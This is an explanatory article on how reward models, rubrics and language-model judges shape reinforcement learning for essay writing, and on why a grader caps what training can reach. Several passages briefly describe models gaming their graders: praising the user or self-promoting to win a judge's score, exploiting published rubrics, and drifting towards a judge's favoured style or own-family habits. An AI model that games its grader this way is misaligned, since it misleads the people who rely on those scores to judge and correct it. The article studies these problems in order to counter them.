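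In the main baseline, the same judge gave each response a mark from 1 to 10 without a rubric. Rubrics improved the trained model's score over this baseline by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and by up to 7% on a multiple-choice science test. Both relative gains came from a variant that doesn't use the formula above, in which the judge read the rubric and then gave one overall mark. Gunjal and colleagues found the formula's fixed sum easier to interpret but somewhat brittle.

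GPT-4o mini also graded the final HealthBench responses, so some of the gain could reflect how that model grades. The multiple-choice result is more reliable evidence because it is scored against correct answers. Neither result measures the quality of prose, and few essay prompts have requirements as definite as the doses or diagnoses that a medical rubric can include.

A smaller experiment in the same paper is closer to essay scoring, where there is no reference answer. On 1,000 held-out HealthBench prompts, training with plain marks gave a score of 23.9%. Letting the judge see a reference answer, with no rubric, raised that to 31.7%. Rubrics written without a reference did about as well, at 32.0%, and rubrics written with one reached 35.9%. So a rubric helped even when the model that wrote it saw only the question. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as being concise and correct, performed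 worse than criteria tailored to the question. In another comparison, removing the importance labels changed the score only slightly, from 37.2% to 38.8%.

### Quality, length and instructions

Writing tasks often combine a vague demand for quality with exact requirements, such as a word limit. *LongWriter-Zero*, by Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025), trains a model to write texts of thousands of words using three separate rewards. The first comes from a reward model trained on human comparisons of writing quality. The second checks length against a range that a language model estimates from the request. When the request is for 3,000 words, an essay of 2,700 to 3,300 words scores 1 and an essay of 1,350 words scores 0.5. The third checks that the output is a planning passage followed by the finished text. It also penalises repetition, since a model could otherwise reach the required length by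 repeating paragraphs.

The training program computes an advantage for each reward separately, then averages the three advantages. This keeps a reward with large values from dominating the others. It also makes small differences in quality within a group count as much as large differences in length.

The finished LongWriter-Zero model scored 8.69 out of 10 on WritingBench, a collection of over 1,000 writing requests, each with its own criteria. Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, scored 8.68 overall but did better in literature and art, with 8.7 to LongWriter-Zero's 8.4. Three human annotators preferred LongWriter-Zero to Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek R1 overall, though they declared more ties than the automatic judge.

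Wu and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning with imitation of long example texts. They used Elo ratings, in which a model gains points when a judge prefers its writing to another model's. Imitation gave a rating of 964 and reinforcement learning 1,221. With extra pretraining on books, reports and academic papers, imitation reached only 971, while reinforcement learning reached 1,447. Planning before writing raised the Elo rating from 668 to 1,221, but it raised the other automatic measure, the WritingBench score, only from 8.04 to 8.12.

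Averaging rewards has the same weakness as adding up criteria. A beautifully written essay that ignores the word limit can still come out ahead. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RLMR*, deal with this by subtracting a penalty from every text that breaks an instruction, and they make it just large enough to push all such texts below the group's average:

penalty = (n × highest violating reward + n × margin − sum of rewards) / (n − number of violators)

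Here n is the number of texts in the group, and the margin is how far below the average a text that breaks a rule must score. Suppose three essays earn 8, 7 and 4 for quality, and the first breaks the word limit. With a margin of 1, the penalty is (24 + 3 − 19) / 2 = 4. The rewards become 4, 7 and 4, with a mean of 5, so training makes only the second essay more probable. Without the penalty, training would have favoured the first essay most.

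The same starting model, Qwen2.5-32B, produced these results under different rewards:

| Reward in training | Writing quality (WritingBench, out of 10) | Complex instructions followed |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 6.14 | 74.8% |
| Quality only | 7.05 | 68.4% |
| Instructions only | 5.73 | 83.9% |
| Plain average of both | 7.13 | 73.9% |
| RLMR | 7.93 | 79.0% |

Training on a single reward made the model worse at what that reward left out. (The paper's text gives 6.35 for quality in the second row, but its results table gives 7.05.) RLMR did better than a plain average on both measures, but the penalty was only part of the reason. The method also discards groups that offer little to learn from because every text scores very high, every text scores very low, or every text breaks an instruction. Without that filter, its quality score was 7.34, so most of its lead in quality depended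 on the filter.

In the human evaluation, RLMR won outright in 45.5% of comparisons with the quality-only model and 33.5% of those with the model trained on the plain average. The rest were ties and losses. The abstract suggests a stronger result, reporting that experts preferred RLMR in 72.75% of comparisons. Liao and colleagues illustrate the differences between the models with a doctor's reply to a grateful patient, which had to open and close with exact sentences. The quality-only model wrote a warm letter without the required opening. The model trained on the plain average included both sentences, but the text between them was formulaic.

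### Kimi K2 as its own judge

The Chinese company Moonshot had its model Kimi K2 judge its own writing. According to the blog post *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better*, Moonshot first trained the model on human preference data so it could judge competently. One copy of the model then wrote responses to a wide range of prompts, and another compared the responses in pairs using three rubrics.

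The core rubric covers clarity and relevance, conversational fluency, and an objective tone without flattery. A second rubric forbids opening with praise for the user and explaining why the response is good, since either could raise the judge's score. Moonshot wrote a third rubric for particular contexts but hasn't published it. Moonshot also continued to train the model on tasks with checkable answers, so that the judge would improve along with the writer.

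Kimi K2 led a public leaderboard for creative writing in 2025, but the ranking doesn't show how much the self-judging contributed, since Moonshot also changed much else about how it trained the model. Moonshot acknowledged that the rubrics encourage confident, assertive answers even on ambiguous or subjective questions, because they favour clarity and discourage self-qualification. This is a serious fault for essays on disputed questions, because a careful writer sometimes needs to say that the evidence is mixed, and the essay would score lower for it.

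### Rubrics for each request, and rubrics that change

Criteria general enough for every request miss what a particular essay needs. *Writer-R1* (Zhao, Zu and colleagues, 2026) therefore has a language model build a rubric for each writing request. The model first generates 15 to 20 possible criteria, then merges them into 5 to 8, and finally describes what a text must do to earn each level of marks. For the quality of an argument, the levels might depend on whether the evidence is relevant, whether it supports the conclusion, and whether the essay explains the connection. Merging keeps the rubric from counting the same quality twice under two criteria. An essay still earns nothing for meeting a requirement that is missing from the list.

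The writing model also receives the rubric with the request, first while imitating the best of five example texts and then during reinforcement learning. For new requests, a second small model supplies the rubric. The whole procedure raised the WritingBench score of Qwen3-4B, a small model, from 0.681 to 0.863 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of that gain came from imitation with rubrics, which had already raised the score to 0.816 before reinforcement learning. When a model wrote the rubrics in one go, without the separate steps, the final score was only 0.766.

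Some of the improvement probably comes from seeing the criteria. A larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, scored 0.796 on the same benchmark and, without any training, 0.864 after revising its texts with feedback based on automatically written rubrics. Four human experts also graded the trained models' texts, and their average score for the small model rose from 0.546 to 0.708. But they used the same criteria as the automatic judges, so their grades don't test whether the criteria miss something important.

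Each rubric in Writer-R1 stays fixed throughout training. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *EvoRS* that rubrics should change, because one that separates good essays from bad ones early in training may give nearly all of them the same score later. In their method, a language-model agent examines recent texts and their rewards every five training steps, looking for a weakness in the grading. It proposes several repairs, tries each on the same texts, and adopts the best one, or leaves the grading unchanged if none helps.

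Fixing a rubric can involve changing how scores are calculated as well as changing the criteria. Suppose essays have started to include invented statistics. Adding a criterion about evidence might lower their scores only slightly, because they still do well on the other criteria. A separate penalty for invented statistics would lower their scores much more.

Changing the rewards during training helped writing modestly. Qwen3-4B started with a WritingBench score of 54.9 out of 100 and reached 57.0 with changing rewards, 56.5 with a fixed rubric for each request, and 56.3 with one fixed rubric for all requests. The two kinds of fixed rubric therefore achieved roughly three-quarters and two-thirds of the gain. In role-playing, changing rewards raised the score from 60.9 to 65.7, while both kinds of fixed rubric left it about a point below the starting model. Li, Chen and colleagues also used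 the final version of their grading system from the start of a new training run. The writing score reached only 56.3, which suggests that the best grading depends on how the model currently writes.

These scores can't be compared across papers. On the same benchmark, Qwen3-4B starts at 68.1 out of 100 in *Writer-R1* and at 54.9 in *EvoRS*. That gap is about six times as large as the improvement *EvoRS* reports. Much of it is probably because *Writer-R1* uses the benchmark's own judge, while *EvoRS* averages the scores of three other judges.

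### What a checklist adds and what it misses

Breaking a judgement into criteria makes judges more reliable, at least in medicine. Gunjal and colleagues took clinical answers that practitioners had approved and deliberately altered a copy of each. Judges of every size picked the approved answer more often when they had a rubric, and the smallest judges improved most. Models trained with various judges also scored higher when the judges had rubrics (0.250 to 0.279) than when they didn't (0.220 to 0.254), so the weakest judge with a rubric nearly matched the best one without.

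Rubrics also let developers see where a grade comes from. In *MetaRubric* (2026), the judge is instructed to give a yes-or-no verdict on every criterion and a reason that cites specific evidence. It must look for substance and ignore tone, headings and mere overlap with the topic. A developer can then find the criterion that lowered an essay's reward and check whether the judge was right. The reasons may be unreliable, though, because the judge has to write each verdict first. Unless it has reasoned about the criterion beforehand, it can only justify a verdict it has already given.

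The main drawback is that the model gets no reward for strengths the rubric doesn't list. The essay on cars got no reward for its closing sentence, and neither would a good joke, a surprising comparison or an honest admission of doubt. A developer can add criteria for style and originality, but these are hard to define precisely, so they bring back the vagueness that the rubric was meant to remove. A later section covers attempts to learn better criteria from expert texts. A published list also gives the model specific criteria to exploit, as the section on over-optimisation explains.

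Scoring each criterion separately can miss how the parts of an essay work together. An essay might meet every criterion by stating a position, giving evidence and answering an objection, yet its argument can still fail because the evidence supports a different claim from the one the objection attacks. A good essay can also lose marks for an unclear opening because it deliberately holds back its position until the end. This may be one reason why Gunjal and colleagues got better results when the judge read the rubric and gave one overall mark. An overall mark can reflect how the parts work together, but it doesn't show how much each criterion counted.

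### Judges that prefer their own writing

A judge may also favour a text because it resembles what the judge would have written. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI found that recent models working on research tasks preferred their own output to better human work.

In reinforcement learning, part of this bias cancels out. If the judge adds the same bonus to every essay from the writing model, the group's mean rises by that amount and the advantages stay the same. The bias matters when it differs between essays in a group. If the judge gives higher scores to essays with its own habitual phrases and neat three-part structures, training makes the writing more like the judge's. The bias also matters when the judge compares essays with human-written references, because it might rank almost any model's essay above a better human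 one.

Several of the recipes above use closely related models as writer and judge. Kimi K2 judged its own writing. LongWriter-Zero, its quality reward model and the judges that produced its WritingBench scores and Elo ratings all derive from Qwen2.5, Alibaba's model family. Wu and colleagues warn that a single judge may favour models from its own family, and they checked their results with GPT-4.1 and human annotators. The *EvoRS* evaluation averaged three judges from different developers. Such checks can reveal an inflated score, but only after the model has learned from its training judge's preferences.

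## Why the grader limits what training can reach

A reward model, a rubric and a language-model judge all reduce an essay to a score, and training responds only to that score. Each of these graders has a ceiling, a level of true quality above which better essays no longer get higher scores. A teacher who can easily tell a weak essay from a competent one may still give a competent essay and a brilliant one the same mark, because they see no difference between them.

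Silver and Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that having people judge a model's output without measuring its consequences "usually leads to an impenetrable ceiling on the agent's performance". A model can't discover a better strategy if the person rating it doesn't appreciate that strategy.

It is easy to read three different claims into this argument:

- The writing model can't write better essays than its grader could write.
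- The writing model can't be right more often than its grader is.
- Training gives the writing model no push towards quality that its grader can't recognise.

The grader limits training when a better essay earns no higher grade, even on average. The grader's own writing ability doesn't set the limit, because the reward depends on how the grader judges essays. Karpathy's *RLHF is just barely RL* (2024) gives the example of a poem about paperclips, where an average person would struggle to write a good one but could pick one from a few candidates. Frequent grading mistakes don't set a firm limit either, since mistakes unrelated to quality tend to cancel out over many essays. The next section describes how models can write better than the grader and learn despite its mistakes. Neither method helps when average grades don't rise with quality.

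### Why equal grades leave the odds alone

The formula for the best possible model under a KL penalty, which appeared earlier without its proof, shows where the push runs out. For a single prompt, training tries to maximise this total:

sum over all essays of [p × G − β × p × log(p / p₀)]

Here p is the trained model's probability of writing an essay, p₀ is the starting model's probability, G is the grade and β is the weight of the penalty. The probabilities must add up to 1, so training can raise one only by lowering others. At the maximum, moving a tiny amount of probability from one essay to another can't increase the total. Every essay must therefore offer the same gain per unit of added probability:

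G − β × (log(p / p₀) + 1) = the same constant for every essay

Solving for p gives the earlier formula, with Z as the constant for the prompt:

p = p₀ × e^(G/β) / Z

*EXACT* (2026), a paper on adapting language models to individual users, gives this proof and shows that there is only one maximum. Dividing the formula for essay A by the formula for essay B removes Z:

odds of A over B after training = odds before training × e^((grade of A − grade of B) / β)

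This equation doesn't include true quality. When the grades are equal, their difference is zero, and zero divided by any β is zero, so the last factor is 1 however weak the penalty is.

*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) treats the same formula as Bayes's rule for updating beliefs. The starting model's probabilities act as the prior beliefs and e^(G/β) as the evidence. Two essays with equal grades are like two hypotheses that fit the evidence equally well, so the update doesn't change how likely one is relative to the other.

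If a grader's marks vary from one reading to the next, G is the average mark. A grader can therefore be wrong often and still move training in the right direction. Suppose essay A is better than essay B, and a judge who gives the winner 1 and the loser 0 picks A only 55% of the time. The average marks are then 0.55 for A and 0.45 for B. With β at 0.04, training multiplies the odds of the model writing A rather than B by about 12. Those odds stay the same only if the average marks are equal.

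### A teacher who sees no difference above 6

Imagine a teacher who marks accurately up to 6 out of 10 but can't tell apart any essays above that level, and gives them all a 6. Before training, the model writes essays of four qualities, and most of them are poor. The formula gives these results:

| True quality | Teacher's grade | Before training | After training, β = 1 | After training, β = 0.25 | Perfect grader, β = 0.25 |
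|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 40% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 5 | 40% | 40% | 4% | 0% |
| 7 | 6 | 18% | 49% | 87% | 0.3% |
| 9 | 6 | 2% | 5% | 10% | 99.7% |
| **Average quality** | | **4.6** | **6.1** | **7.1** | **9.0** |

Training improves the essays a great deal, raising their average quality above 6. But essays of quality 7 are still nine times as common as essays of quality 9, as they were before training. However small β gets, the average can't pass 7.2, which is the average quality of the starting model's essays above the teacher's limit. If the starting model wrote as many 9s as 7s, training with the same teacher could raise the average to 8. The result therefore depends on both the grader and how often the starting model writes each of the essays that the grader can't tell apart.

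Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, give a general formula for any grader whose grade depends only on true quality:

average quality after training = average of (quality × e^(grade/β)) / average of e^(grade/β)

Both averages are over the starting model's texts. Since the weight e^(grade/β) grows very quickly with the grade, mistakes in grading the best texts harm the result far more than mistakes in grading the worst. Zhang and colleagues calculated the effect for a model whose texts were spread evenly over the quality scale. If the grader ranked only the top 10% correctly and misjudged the rest, the trained model came close to the best possible result once it had moved a moderate distance from its starting point. Ranking the top 40% correctly was enough for nearly optimal results at every distance. If the grader reversed the order of the best texts, results could look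 acceptable at first but collapsed as the model moved further away.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a grader that is better at telling the best answers apart produces a better model. An excellent answer and a merely great one often get the same rubric score because both meet every criterion. The researchers showed GPT-4.1 pairs of answers and had it add criteria that captured the differences between them. They then trained Qwen3-8B-Base, a small model, with each version of the rubrics and compared each trained model's answers with those of a stronger version of the same model.

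| Rubrics used in training | Wins on general requests | Wins on medical questions | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 31.3% | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| Revised using one pair of good answers | 33.5% | 22.4% | 0.291 |
| Revised using one pair of great answers | 36.8% | 26.5% | 0.316 |
| Revised using four varied pairs of great answers | 39.7% | 34.4% | 0.351 |

The good answers came from a cheaper Gemini model and the great ones from a stronger one. Distinguishing between great answers helped more than distinguishing between good ones, as expected from the ceiling argument. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and decided which answers won, so the win rates partly measure how well the rubrics matched GPT-4.1's own judgments. The HealthBench scores are better evidence because they use physicians' criteria. The gains could also come partly from useful content in the stronger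 model's answers, which the rubrics would pass on to the trained model.

### What happens within a group of essays

*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* notes that practical methods such as GRPO only approximate the objective behind these formulas. The same limit appears in GRPO's arithmetic. Suppose the model writes four essays on banning private cars, with true qualities of 3, 5, 7 and 9. The teacher grades them 3, 5, 6 and 6. The mean grade is 5 and the standard deviation is 1.22, so the advantages are −1.63, 0, +0.82 and +0.82. Training makes the worst essay less probable and the two best more probable. The teacher can't distinguish the 7 from the 9, but this does little harm at this stage.

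Later in training, the model writes four essays with true qualities of 7, 8, 9 and 9. The teacher gives them all a 6, so every advantage is zero.

Real graders rarely give perfectly equal marks, because they notice things other than quality. Suppose the teacher adds a point for ornament, such as elaborate metaphors, and finds it in the first and last essays:

| True quality | Ornate? | Grade without the extra point | Advantage | Grade with the extra point | Advantage |
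|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Yes | 6 | 0 | 7 | +1 |
| 8 | No | 6 | 0 | 6 | −1 |
| 9 | No | 6 | 0 | 6 | −1 |
| 9 | Yes | 6 | 0 | 7 | +1 |

Training now makes the weakest essay more likely and one of the two best essays less likely. The teacher's slight preference for metaphors had little influence when the essays differed in ways the teacher could recognise. In this group, that preference determines the whole update, and dividing by the standard deviation makes the advantages about as large as in the first group.

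### The effect of one training step

A group pushes quality up if the average of each essay's true quality times its advantage is positive, and down if it is negative. For the ornate group, the average is (7 − 8 − 9 + 9) / 4 = −0.25, so quality falls.

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, derive the general rule:

change in average true reward ≈ η × average of (true reward × grader's advantage)

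The symbol η (eta) stands for the training step size. In the experiments, the "true reward" is a score from a stronger language model acting as the expert. For essays, the true reward can represent true quality.

A model's average quality is the sum, over all possible essays, of each essay's probability times its quality. When a training step changes these probabilities, the average changes by the sum of each essay's change in probability times its quality. If the step changes each essay's probability by η × its current probability × its advantage, substituting that change into the sum gives the rule.

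| True qualities | Grades | Average of quality × advantage | The same average with a perfect grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 5, 7, 9 | 3, 5, 6, 6 | +2.04 | +2.24 |
| 7, 8, 9, 9 | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 0 | +0.83 |
| 7, 8, 9, 9 | 7, 6, 6, 7 | −0.25 | +0.83 |

In the first group, the teacher provides 91% of the push that a perfect grader would. In the last group, suppose each essay starts with a probability of 25% and η is 0.1. Each ornate essay's probability rises to 27.5% and each plain essay's falls to 22.5%. Average quality drops from 8.25 to 8.225, a change of 0.1 × −0.25, which matches the rule.

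The damage to quality depends on which essays are ornate. If the ornate essays had been the two 9s, the average product would have been +0.75, and the teacher's taste for metaphors would have raised quality by accident. Over many prompts, the effects on quality roughly cancel out if ornament is unrelated to quality. If weaker essays tend to be more ornate, quality declines steadily. Either way, the essays become more ornate, because training on any group that mixes plain and ornate essays makes ornate writing more likely.

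The rule also shows that the limit depends on whether the grader's advantages rise and fall with true quality on the essays the model currently writes, not on the grader's accuracy on typical essays. Accuracy on weaker essays doesn't help once the model has stopped writing them. Errors unrelated to quality add nothing to the average product, although they make the training updates weaker and noisier.

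Ye and Benton's rule mainly assumes that the step is small and that each text's probability moves independently, in proportion to its advantage. The step must be small because the essays and the grader's advantages can change a lot over many steps. The probabilities don't move independently in a real neural network, where the same parameters affect every text. Making one essay more probable also makes similar essays more probable, including essays on other prompts. A model could therefore learn careful argument from essays that the teacher can judge and use it in essays that the teacher can't. It could spread a bad habit in the same way. So the model could still improve above the ceiling as a side effect, even though the ceiling argument rules out a direct push from the reward there.

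In practice, the rule is useful but unreliable. A developer can estimate the agreement between grader and expert before training, though Ye and Benton needed on the order of a thousand graded samples to measure it cleanly. They found that when agreement was positive, training "sometimes but not always" raised the expert's score. They also found that agreement fell during training, which a later section examines.

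### When grades barely differ

A grader can rank essays correctly but give them almost the same score. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that this slows training, even if the ranking is perfect. The minimum time needed for a given improvement grows with the inverse cube root of the reward's variance among the texts the model is likely to write, so reducing that variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the minimum ten times as long.

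Accuracy doesn't measure this problem because it ignores the size of the gap between scores. Razin and colleagues proved that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with a very inaccurate one. In their experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, an imperfect reward sometimes gave better results than the true reward because it separated the model's texts more clearly. This is further evidence against treating a grader's accuracy as a limit on the model.

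They also proved that the same reward model can give clearly different scores to one writing model's texts and nearly equal scores to another's. So a grader who is very useful for training a beginner may be useless for training an expert. The proofs cover a simplified form of training with exact calculations and leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which enlarges small differences in reward.

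One way to reduce ties is to use a finer marking scale. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) compared true-or-false verdicts with scores from 0 to 10 in training on medical and scientific questions. The finer scores reduced ties between responses in all eight settings, and in seven of them there were fewer groups in which every response got the same reward. Models trained with finer scores did better in seven of eight comparisons with the more capable judge, but in only three of eight with the other. Breaking ties evidently helps only when the judge has good reasons for the extra distinctions, unlike the teacher who breaks ties by giving a bonus for ornament.

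Another remedy is to change the prompts. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) notes that a judge "has nothing to discriminate" when a prompt is so easy that every response is equally good. Its method uses a language model to compare pairs of responses, find prompts that no longer challenge the writing model, and make them harder. On three tests of following detailed instructions, the method did better on average than other ways of choosing prompts.

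Harder prompts could help the teacher too. If the model has to discuss the car ban using three conflicting studies, its four essays might have qualities of 3, 4, 5 and 6, and the teacher could rank them again. But a judge that sees no difference between two essays can't tell whether they are equally good or whether it has missed something. Harder prompts solve the problem when the essays are equally good, but when the judge has missed a difference, they help only if they produce flaws that the judge can see.

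### What a grader has to recognise

The ceiling argument depends on what a grader can recognise, and recognising quality takes more than attentive reading. *Reflections on the feasibility of scalable oversight*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes grading as checking work against a list of criteria, even if the list exists only as gut feeling. Checking work against a list is generally easier than producing work that meets it. But the list may be incomplete, and noticing what is missing can take a deeper understanding of the subject than producing work that meets the list.

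The post describes a hypothetical banker in 2007 who trains a trading program by rating its proposals. The program suggests mortgage-backed securities, which have been paying high interest at apparently low risk, and the banker rates them highly. Betting against them looks crazy and gets a low rating. The banker applies the profession's criteria competently, but those criteria omit the risk that the housing market will collapse. To add it, the banker would need to understand the wider market better than most professionals did.

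The banker gives the better proposal a lower mark than the worse one, so the reward pushes the program away from it. In 2007, a grader could have marked down an essay that predicted the crash in the same way, even if the prose had been better. A grader may therefore have a high ceiling for style and a low one for economic reasoning in the same essay, so the example's single cut-off at 6 is a simplification.

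### Essays about a game

OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) proposed building an AI system that could solve the remaining problems of alignment, which means making AI do what people intend. To build it, the company planned to use human feedback and AI that helps people evaluate. Such a system might write up its research as essays, which human researchers would have to judge. A critic of the plan responded with a thought experiment about a game called X.

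Suppose a very intelligent person has to become a world expert at a game without being told the rules or being able to play. The person writes essays on how to play well and gets marks from people who are somewhat familiar with the game but don't understand it clearly. The critic thought this might conceivably work but probably wouldn't. The essays would improve in whatever ways the markers could judge, such as clarity and agreement with common opinion about the game. But if the markers couldn't tell which of two strategies was stronger, the writer couldn't learn it from their marks.

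The thought experiment replied to the suggestion that a sufficiently intelligent model could go beyond its feedback, as people often apply skills in areas where nobody trained them. The critic argued that intelligence can't replace contact with the problem, because even a brilliant person needs some information about what the game is.

Real language models usually know more than the writer in the thought experiment. A model may have read the rulebook and thousands of games during pretraining, so it may already tend to give good advice before anyone marks its essays. By the formula for the odds, marks that don't distinguish between strategies wouldn't change that tendency. Essays can also include reasons, unlike moves in a game, and markers may be able to follow an argument they couldn't have thought of themselves. But markers who understand the game poorly may also find a bad argument convincing.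 The thought experiment is most persuasive for questions on which neither the model's reading nor the markers' knowledge gives much guidance, and original research raises many of those.

Karpathy makes a comparison with Go, a board game in which computers have surpassed the best human players. He imagines collecting 100,000 human judgements about which of two board positions looks better, training a reward model on them, and then training a Go program to reach positions that score highly. He concludes that this would not have led to anything interesting, partly because looking good to people isn't the same as winning. Training the program by having it play the game would instead reward it for winning.

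AlphaGo Zero learned from winning and losing instead. Silver and Hassabis (2017) describe in *AlphaGo Zero* how it started with random moves and played only against itself. After three days, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. It also developed unconventional strategies. Human judges might well have marked down some of those moves, but a move that helps win the game raises the reward whether or not anyone understands it.

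A win-or-lose reward can still stop providing useful information if the opponent is too weak. A program that wins every game gets the same reward every time, so its advantages are all zero, like those of the four essays that all got a 6. AlphaGo Zero avoided this because its opponent improved at the same rate. Essays can also compete with one another, as in the tournaments described earlier, and the competition gets harder as the model improves. But an essay tournament needs a judge to pick the winner, whereas Go has rules that determine it. If the judge can't distinguish the better of two excellent essays, the result of their match can't help the model improve.

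Silver and Sutton call a reward grounded when it comes from the consequences of an action rather than from someone's advance opinion of it. A grounded reward can still come from a person. Someone who eats a cake and reports that it tasted good is giving one, whereas an expert who reads the recipe and predicts that the cake will taste good is giving a prejudgement. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) note in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that rewards from game results or running code may still depend on rules that people wrote, even though nobody has to judge each new attempt.

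A grounded reward, which measures a consequence of the output, avoids the grader's limits only if that consequence is the one that matters. The goal in Go is to win, so a reward for winning leaves out nothing that makes one player better than another. An essay on banning cars has no single result like this, because it can serve several purposes and may do very well at one and badly at another.

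## How a model can write better than its grader

The ceiling argument is only that training gives no push towards quality the grader can't recognise. A model may still write better essays than its grader could, or be right more often than its grader. This can happen because people often recognise better writing than they can produce, because independent mistakes by different graders cancel out, and perhaps because a strong model can learn more from a weak grader's labels than the grader knew.

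### Choosing from many drafts

In Karpathy's example, most people could pick out a good poem about paperclips but could not write one. This illustrates the judging-writing gap, the difference between the best text a grader can recognise and the best it can produce. It exists because a writer has to search through an enormous number of possible texts, while a judge only has to compare the few it is given.

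Suppose the quality of a model's essays is normally distributed, with a mean of 60 out of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. A reader who always recognises the best essay would pick one that scores 65.6 on average when choosing from two, 77.7 from 16, and 85.1 from 100. The reader doesn't need to be able to write an essay that good. Reinforcement learning then makes essays like the chosen ones more common, until a typical essay is about as good as the ones the reader used to pick. New essays vary around that level, and the reader can choose the best of them again.

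Real readers make mistakes. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, derive the average gain from letting a judge choose between two drafts:

gain = average difference in quality × (judge's accuracy − 1/2)

The accuracy here gives more weight to pairs that differ more. In the example, two essays differ by 11.3 marks on average, so a perfect judge gains 5.6 marks. A judge who is right 70% of the time, regardless of the size of the difference, gains 2.3. The gain is zero if the drafts are all equally good or the judge can only guess, and negative if the judge tends to prefer the worse draft. Motwani and colleagues also prove that when the reward is the share of comparisons won, one small training step raises average quality in proportion to this gain.

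They tested whether small language models have such a gap. A model wrote several stories on the same prompt, compared every pair, and picked the story that won most often. GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, preferred the picked story to a single draft more than half the time, even with only two drafts to choose from. The advantage grew with the number of drafts and was larger for an 8-billion-parameter model than for a 4-billion-parameter one.

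### Summaries that beat the originals

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2020) was an early demonstration with human graders. It used Reddit posts that included a short summary by the poster. The researchers first trained models to imitate these summaries. Graders then compared pairs of summaries, and the researchers trained a reward model on the graders' choices and used it for reinforcement learning.

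Models trained on graders' choices wrote better summaries than the posters whose summaries served as examples. Graders preferred the summaries from a model with 1.3 billion parameters to the posters' own 61% of the time. A model with 6.7 billion parameters, trained the same way, won about 70% of its comparisons, or 65% after a correction for its longer summaries. A model ten times as large as the first that had only imitated the posters won 43%, so its summaries were slightly worse than the examples.

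The posters were not the graders, though, and people summarising their own Reddit posts may not put in much effort. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, a shorter account of the project, acknowledges that the posters' summaries weren't the best possible and that the models had probably not reached human level. Nobody compared the models' summaries with the graders' own, so the study is only indirect evidence that graders can recognise better summaries than they can write.

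Careful judging was essential. In an earlier project, according to OpenAI, graders often gave high ratings to summaries that the researchers considered average, and the trained models produced similar summaries. For the 2020 study, the researchers hired about 80 contractors, explained what they meant by a good summary, and monitored how often the contractors agreed with them. They ended up agreeing on 77% of comparisons.

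Stiennon and colleagues also tried generating many summaries and keeping the one with the highest score, without further training. When they scored the summaries with ROUGE, an automatic measure of how much wording a summary shares with a reference, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with a reward model. Generating more drafts helps only as long as the drafts with higher scores are still better.

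### Law professors judge their colleagues

A more recent study used judges who had written competing answers themselves. For *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (2026), Salinas, Frieders and colleagues recruited 16 professors who taught contract law from the same casebook. The researchers chose 40 questions of the kind students ask in office hours, and each professor wrote short answers to some of them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM also answered, and NotebookLM had access to the casebook. The professors then compared anonymous pairs of answers and chose the one they would rather give a student.

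In 2,918 comparisons, professors preferred the models' answers to their colleagues' answers about 75% of the time. Each of the 16 judges preferred the models' answers in at least 56% of comparisons. The judges also flagged 12.1% of the answers written by professors as likely to mislead students or hinder their learning, against 3.5% of the models' answers. Individual professors' win rates against the models ranged from 3% to 51%.

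As a group, then, the professors recognised better answers than they usually wrote. The models hadn't been trained on these professors' judgements, but the result shows that such judgements could reward better writing than most of the professors produced. Effort may explain some of the difference, since professors answering a batch of routine questions are probably not doing their best work. The tasks were also much shorter than essays. The 16 volunteers came from a pool of 60, and a larger share of them were from leading law schools than in the pool as a whole.

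Salinas and colleagues examined whether better writers are also better judges. They measured each professor's writing skill by how often the professor's answers won, and judging skill by how closely the professor's choices followed the quality of other people's answers. Professors who wrote weaker answers were about as sensitive to quality as those who wrote the best ones. The study found no sign that only good writers can judge good writing, but with only 16 judges, it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

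### Does polish explain the preference?

Language models write fluently and organise answers neatly, so the professors might have rewarded presentation. Salinas and colleagues checked this by measuring seven surface features of each answer: length, structure, clarity, confidence of tone, references to legal authorities, signs of nuanced reasoning, and teaching devices such as questions. Only length was significantly and positively associated with winning. Clarity, measured by a standard readability formula, and teaching devices were associated with losing.

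They then predicted the models' win rates from these features alone. The models consistently won more often than predicted, especially in the comparisons where the features favoured them least. Surface features therefore explain part of the preference. The rest could come from better legal content, as the researchers suggest, but it could also come from polish that word counts and readability formulas don't measure, such as a well-chosen example or a smooth transition.

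The models' lower rate of harmful answers is some evidence that their content is better, because a judge has to notice a possible harm to flag it. But mistakes may be harder to notice in fluent writing. A stronger test would be to rewrite all the answers in the same style and have the professors judge them again. If the models' lead then nearly disappeared, a model trained on such judgements would mostly have been learning presentation.

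### Training a model on its own judgement

Motwani and colleagues used the gap between how well a model judges and how well it writes by having a model judge its own stories. The small model Qwen3-4B wrote eight stories on each prompt. A frozen copy of the model compared them in pairs on one criterion at a time, and each story's reward was the share of the other seven that it beat. Training began with a single criterion, whether the story did what the prompt asked. The researchers added another every 100 steps until there were 13, the last of which was originality. Each new criterion took half of the total weight, and the older ones shared the rest.

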